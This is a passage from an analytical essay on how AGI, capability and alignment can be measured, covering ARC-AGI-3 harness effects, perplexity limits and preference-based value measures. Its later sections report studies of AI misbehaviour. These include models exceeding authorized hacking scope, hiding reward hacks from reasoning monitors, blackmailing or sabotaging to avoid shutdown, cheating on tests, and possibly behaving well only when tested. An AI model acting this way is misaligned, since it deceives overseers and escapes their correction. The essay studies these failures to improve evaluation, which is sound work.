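DeepMind's later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) takes the missing list of abilities from cognitive science. It names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

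For each faculty, testers would give a system varied tasks that were not part of its training. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and record what share of the people the system outperformed. This would produce a human percentile for each of the ten faculties instead of a single overall score. A system below the median person on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, because no practical sample captures the full range of what people can do.

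They list construct validity as a source of uncertainty, because a task meant to test one faculty may draw on another, or the system may have seen the answers in training. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for example, the test no longer measures its memory. They also found that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so in March 2026 this framework too largely lacked the tests it needed. Like its predecessor, it does not mention Bridgman, and it plainly draws on the psychologists whose ideas replaced his.

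*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this by adapting psychologists' tests for people to cover ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological model of how human abilities are organized. Each ability contributes a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories.

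A single total is easy to track, but because the ten abilities are weighted equally, a system with full marks on nine and none on memory would score 90 percent, even though it could not remember what its employer had told it the day before. The kind of profile Burnell and colleagues propose would show this failure. They also criticize existing benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

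The computer scientist François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can give a machine almost any particular skill by supplying enough data and built-in knowledge, just as a student can pass an exam by memorizing past papers. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests Chollet began, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Defining intelligence this way also gives a reason not to call Block's machine intelligent, since its programmers had prepared every answer in advance.

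Aguilera Briones concludes that the levels, the psychometric score and skill-acquisition efficiency are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one. To show that the choice of definition matters, the paper applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution, but the definitions can clearly give different results for the same system.

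This is close to Bridgman's rule that each procedure defines its own concept, and it describes the definitions fairly. Whether the properties are in fact separate is partly an empirical question. In people, learning speed and knowledge are different properties, but they tend to go together because fast learners usually end up knowing more. Something similar might be true of AI systems, but a high correlation between the measures would be weak evidence for it, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Researchers would need to compare systems of similar age and cost. They would also need to check, as Campbell and Fiske advised, that two measures of general intelligence agree more closely with each other than with measures of something else.

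Two models can score the same on one test and very differently on another, even when both tests were designed for the same definition. ARC Prize's results table lists two models from autumn 2026, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which both scored 96.5 percent on its first benchmark. They scored 81.7 and 83.9 percent on the second, and 2.55 and 72.44 percent on the third, ARC-AGI-3. The third benchmark may require abilities that the others don't, such as exploring before acting, but some of the difference could also come from how the testers connected each model to the test.

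### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) observes that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while machines still lacked essential faculties by others.

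ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games won. Human testers could solve every game, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score at about 48 percent.

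The result depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. With the "provider adapter", it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long histories instead of leaving that to the model. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

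| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most reports compared the best score from each column, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, which come from different effort settings. At low effort the gap is about 80 points, more than twice as large. With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score.

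OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI's engineers changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is specific and Astra's results fit it.

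ARC Prize gave its discussion the heading "Two Harnesses, Two Questions". The standard harness compares models from different companies through one minimal interface. The adapter tests how well a model plays with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize doesn't mention Bridgman, but he would have added that the two procedures define two concepts, which should have different names. This is a sensible rule for reporting, because the claim that Astra "scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

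As a theory of what intelligence is, the rule is open to Hempel's objection that it multiplies concepts without limit. The table alone contains twelve procedures, and ARC Prize tried a further harness in which Astra could write and run its own code, so the rule would give the model thirteen intelligences, which nobody believes it has. We don't need a separate concept for each procedure, because we know roughly why the scores differ. Only one harness gives the model access to its earlier thinking, so one score describes a model that has to rely on its own notes and the other describes a model together with its memory software. Burnell and colleagues had noticed this difficulty and compared it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still preferred to test whole systems, since companies often don't disclose the parts and people use the whole system.

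A calculator may be the wrong comparison here, because the people who played the games remembered their reasoning between moves, though they had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, and with it Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. For comparing Astra with its competitors, the standard harness has the advantage of testing every model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell short of that.

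*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) cites Bridgman and notes that an operationalist could treat capability as synonymous with performance on a specific benchmark. Perrier prefers to assume that AI systems have stable underlying attributes, and to treat consistent and predictive results from a model of an attribute as evidence for that attribute. The harness case favours this approach. OpenAI's engineers asked why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play a puzzle game, because they already believed that the model was more capable than its score indicated. Someone who equated capability with the score would have had no reason to ask.

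None of this makes Astra AGI. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It kept to that position, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world. Brockman's claim is harder to assess because he gave no way to check it. Bridgman in 1927 would have called the claim meaningless until Brockman gave one. It is more natural to say that Brockman meant something, roughly that the model can do most of what people can do with their minds, and left his listeners to choose the evidence.

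Other models soon caught up. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The table does not list the harness used for each result. GPT-5.6's score of 7.78 percent predates the adapter, while GPT-6's 99.95 matches its result with the adapter. The column therefore contains an unmarked change in measurement procedure, of the kind Bridgman warned about.

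### What benchmarks are for

The weaknesses of ARC-AGI-3 are unusually well known because its makers published so much about it. Many other benchmarks are less well documented. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for large language models. More than half either relied on a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or had no definition. For slightly less than half, the developers gave no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

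Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. Their figures don't fully support this, since a test can be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. Some benchmarks also need less validation than others. A company that wants a model to fix bugs in its own software can test it on a fair sample of those bugs and use the result without a theory of intelligence. It would need such a theory to interpret the same score as a measure of "reasoning".

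In *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) quote Chang's version of the "Bridgmanian ideal", that every concept should be independently measurable in every circumstance in which people use it. They find it puzzling that machine-learning researchers have paid so little attention to validity. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers first settle what they mean by a concept, then build an instrument for it, and then check the instrument against the meaning. This reverses Bridgman's order by putting the definition before the operation. Such a fixed sequence may be too strict for a young subject, where people often improve the concept and the instrument together, as the history of the thermometer suggests.

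### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. For a measure, they pointed to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for comparing companies' models by how well they predict text.

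Perplexity has an exact definition. A model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that came next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers reduce in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Perplexity also depends on the text, so companies must use the same text to compare models.

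Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which shared Anthropic's figures and weighed the advantages of basing a limit on loss against drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to mitigate. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. Under a limit on loss, companies would have an incentive to get more out of that stage, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

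Measuring perplexity is thus a clear operation with an uncertain connection to what people want to limit, much like measuring the shrinkage of Wedgwood's clay. Perplexity tracked capability well while companies improved their models mainly through pretraining, but a limit on it would give them a reason to improve their models in other ways. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure such improvement in models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

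## Whether alignment and human values can be operationalized

The question of whether researchers can operationalize alignment can mean whether they can measure it at all, whether a measure could capture everything the word means, or whether a measure stays reliable once developers train systems to do well on it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a thermometer measures temperature without capturing everything the word means, and a school exam may measure knowledge well until teachers start coaching pupils for it.

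### Why developers want a measure

Training adjusts a system to raise some score, so training one on human values requires someone to decide what earns a high score. Developers also have to compare versions and judge whether one is fit to release. If they don't choose a measure openly, they will rely on an unstated one, such as how a few employees felt after trying the system.

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a digital assistant that answers an academic's email. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The assistant refuses because the academic has refused such requests before, but this emergency was serious enough that the academic would have agreed. Hegemann and colleagues argue that designers must be able to measure alignment before they can reduce such failures. This claim is slightly too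 strong, since bakers controlled their ovens before they had thermometers, but it is hard to tell whether a change has helped without a measure of alignment.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model stays within its authorized scope. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack. Testers give a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and record whether it goes beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

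Nobody needs a theory of human values to run this test or to care about the result. Treating the result as a measure of alignment requires more argument, because a model could stay within its target and still mislead its user. The 48 percent also describes the model without the safeguards, so the figure is incomplete without a statement of what OpenAI tested, as with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

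### Preferences in place of values

Most research on aligning AI with human values uses a less direct measure, people's preferences between answers. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. In a common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If 73 percent of raters prefer A, A's score is one point higher than B's.

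The scores would be the same whether every rater leaned mildly towards A or 73 percent held one moral conviction and 27 percent held the opposite. The method was designed to predict choices and leaves out the reasons for them. The academic's past refusals were also choices, and the assistant went wrong by treating them as a complete record of the academic's values.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers on value alignment and answered a set of questions about each. They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90 percent treated values as measurable. Eighty-two percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9 percent based values on principles. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated answers, usually fewer than a hundred, and 91 percent did not specify whose values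 they referred to.

These figures need some caution. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cited four well-known works on training models on human feedback, so a high share of papers using preferences was to be expected. Their readers also disagreed fairly often. On whether a paper defined values, two readers gave the same answer 75 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.22 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But a different sample supports the general finding. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions of value alignment, where they gave any, were "diverse and often shallow".

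A missing definition need not be a serious fault, since psychologists began studying implicit memory with little more than a test for it. Researchers can likewise use preferences as evidence about values without claiming that the two are the same. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the four works that Smart and colleagues started from, acknowledges that its method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly its raters and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. People make Bridgman's mistake when they drop this qualification and call the result "aligned with human values".

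Hegemann and colleagues measure alignment by asking users about it. They collected 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies, cut them to 274, and chose the best 106 with help from seven experts. They then asked 607 people to rate AI systems in six scenarios. The answers fell into two groups, one about whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user and one about whether it acts accordingly. They kept 13 items, and answers from a separate sample of 259 people fell into the same two groups.

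This is construct validation of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described, and it included checks that the scale does not simply measure trust. But Hegemann and colleagues make clear that the construct is *perceived* alignment, because users can't see a system's internal objectives. A system that flattered its users or hid its mistakes might score very well. The scale would still be measuring perceived alignment correctly, but the score would not prove what the system's aims are.

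### Whose values, and who decides

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen et al., 2023) compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally around because each supplies its own. Few people object to AI that is "aligned with human values" while the phrase stays abstract. But when developers collect data, they have to decide which traits count as aligned and who interprets those traits, which means choosing whose values to use.

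Developers have made these decisions very differently. A public website that ranks chatbots asks visitors only which of two answers is better. For its LaMDA chatbot, Google derived its definition of safety from its own AI principles and gave raters detailed guidelines. Anthropic's researchers named helpfulness and harmlessness as goals but mostly let raters decide what the words meant. Disagreement among raters is an error to reduce if a developer wants them to apply a single definition, but it is the result of interest if the developer wants to know how opinions vary.

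Under Bridgman's rule for counting concepts, these procedures define separate kinds of alignment. The rule is more plausible here than for length, since people who disagree about values may not be trying to measure the same thing. Still, nearly everyone would call a system misaligned if it blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Shared judgments like this give "alignment" some meaning before anyone collects data, much as chemists' knowledge of fuel and crucibles gave "temperature" a meaning inside a kiln. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to state which choices they have made in operationalizing alignment, not to stop operationalizing it.

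In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) doubts that the obvious remedy, letting the people affected help choose the measure, will generally work in science. His example is the size of earthquakes. The early Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels of intensity, with criteria such as "general panic", and citizens sent in reports of what they had felt and seen. The results helped people decide where and how to build. But the steps between levels were not equal, and different signs could put the same earthquake at different levels.

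In 1935 Charles Richter introduced magnitude, M = log₁₀(A/A₀(d)), where A is the largest swing on a seismograph at distance d and A₀(d) is the swing that a standard shock would produce there. Seismologists later replaced this with a scale based on the area of the fault that slipped, how far it slipped and how rigid the rock was. This made earthquakes comparable in size everywhere, but one number per earthquake was little use to people who wanted to know how badly their own town would shake. Ohnesorge concludes that a successful quantity often can't also serve the values people started with, so consultation can't be what makes such a measure legitimate.

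Ohnesorge is not writing about AI, and one case can't show how common the conflict is. Seismologists eased that conflict by reviving intensity scales and using them alongside the newer ones. His argument also concerns quantities with equal steps, which developers may not need. OpenAI's 48 percent comes from counting cases, and people can act on it without believing that alignment has units. His example is a better warning against a single alignment score, which might become exact by measuring less of what people wanted to know.

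### A precise notion without a sharp test

Some alignment researchers argue, in online discussions, that human values can be a precise notion even if no test sorts every case. Suppose some data points form a cluster that follows a bell curve with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08. It may be unclear whether a point at the edge belongs to the cluster, but the cluster still has an exact description. The word "tree" may work in a similar way. People can argue about whether a seedling or a felled log is a tree, yet a child learns the word from a few examples, and someone who studies a few trees learns facts that hold for many others. This suggests that the word refers to a real pattern. On this view, a person's values are also a pattern, which the person knows imperfectly and learns more about over time. An aligned system would track this pattern and correct its model of it, without needing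 a complete list of right answers.

Critics in the same discussions reply that a cluster depends on which features people choose to measure, and that the same few examples may fit several patterns. They also object that the approach is circular, because checking whether a method has learned human values well seems to require some understanding of those values already.

The argument refutes the idea that a concept without a decisive test must be vague. Cronbach and Meehl's constructs, such as anxiety, also lack a decisive test. But the argument does not show that values form a pattern as stable as trees do. It also considers only one person at a time, so it leaves out the disagreements between people that concern Kirk and colleagues.

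### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. A measure is usually easier to improve than the thing it stands for, and pressure to improve it favours any method that improves the measure, including methods that leave the thing itself unchanged.

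Google found an example by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

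Judging by the model's solutions, cheating rose by about a quarter during the run, although its reasoning alone would have suggested a fall of more than half. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run after Google had removed the mistake, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end of the original run, so its reasoning was still somewhat useful for detecting cheating, though less than before. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

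Penalizing the conduct itself has a similar difficulty if developers can't always detect it. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a system an extra reward g, and that a monitor catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty c. Breaking the rule raises the system's average reward whenever g is greater than p × c. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues from incentives of this kind that more training can make a system better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

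### Training on the test

Anthropic ran into the same problem with a test of alignment. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compare ways of reducing this misbehaviour, mostly in older Claude models.

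Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more such examples it fell to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of faults. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

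Training that looked much less like the test worked better. In one set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broad audit. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

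The separate audits were a converging operation. If the training had made the model better behaved in general, results on both the test and the audits should have improved. Only the test results did, so the natural conclusion was that the model had learned how to behave in that kind of scenario. An operationalist who defined alignment as passing the test would have had to call the first method a success.

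A measure can remain useful even when models are trained towards it. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy, in other models. Claude could see its methods' scores on certain benchmarks and tried to improve them. The best methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen and on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's research. Anthropic still calls tests like Petri proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The two results are consistent if a measure's usefulness after training depends on how a method raises the score. Developers can find that out only with a measure they have kept out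 of training.

### Situations nobody has tested

Bridgman warned that agreement between procedures where both work is no evidence about cases outside that range. The warning applies to alignment because people want a system to stay aligned in situations nobody has tested yet. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models should follow, varied the principles, and then gave the models identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Knowing how developers trained a system to behave in one set of cases is therefore not enough to predict what it will do in others.

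Even within the tested range, a score of zero does not rule out misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 uses would very probably pass all 100 trials, but it would misbehave about 100 times in a million uses. More trials can lower the 3 percent bound, but only for situations like those in the trials.

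The best reply to Bridgman's warning is that several different indicators, combined with an explanation of the system's behaviour, can support a conclusion about new situations. GPT-6 Astra did well on several of OpenAI's tests besides the one for authorized scope. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, it scored 2.4 percent, compared with 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better). It also never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal, even when OpenAI had made evasion possible and the only way to complete the task.

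Outside tests of a later model support the same conclusion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Campbell and Fiske would also ask whether these tests measure something other than general ability, and there is a little evidence that they do. Astra and Sol had almost equal scores on a broad index of capability in OpenAI's announcement, 61.2 and 60.9, but were far apart on the computer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest capability score of the models compared, 65.7, but scored 9.5 percent on the computer tasks, well behind Astra. However, this comparison covers only a handful of models, and Astra was far ahead of Sol on some other tests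 of ability.

All the tests may share a fault, which is a harder problem. Baum points out that a system able to tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to respect safety rules only during that training. If a system could also recognize tests, it might behave well in all of them, and their agreement would be no more informative than the agreement between schoolchildren's ratings of honesty and courtesy. Cheating on a low-stakes test is a reason to expect worse elsewhere, as the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. Good behaviour on such a test is weaker evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere, because it may have more to gain from misbehaving when the stakes are higher.

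An account of mechanism could help rule this out, much as the kinetic theory strengthened trust in thermometers. Kutasov and colleagues offer the beginnings of one, suggesting that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and stories about admirable AIs made models behave better. But they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work and can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring.

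The inference is therefore fairly good for new tasks of a familiar kind and models much like those already tested. It is much weaker for a far more capable system that could do serious harm before anyone could stop it. Developers can extend the tested range in stages, as Bridgman did with his manganin coil, but they can't safely give a system real power over people's lives to test whether it would misuse that power.
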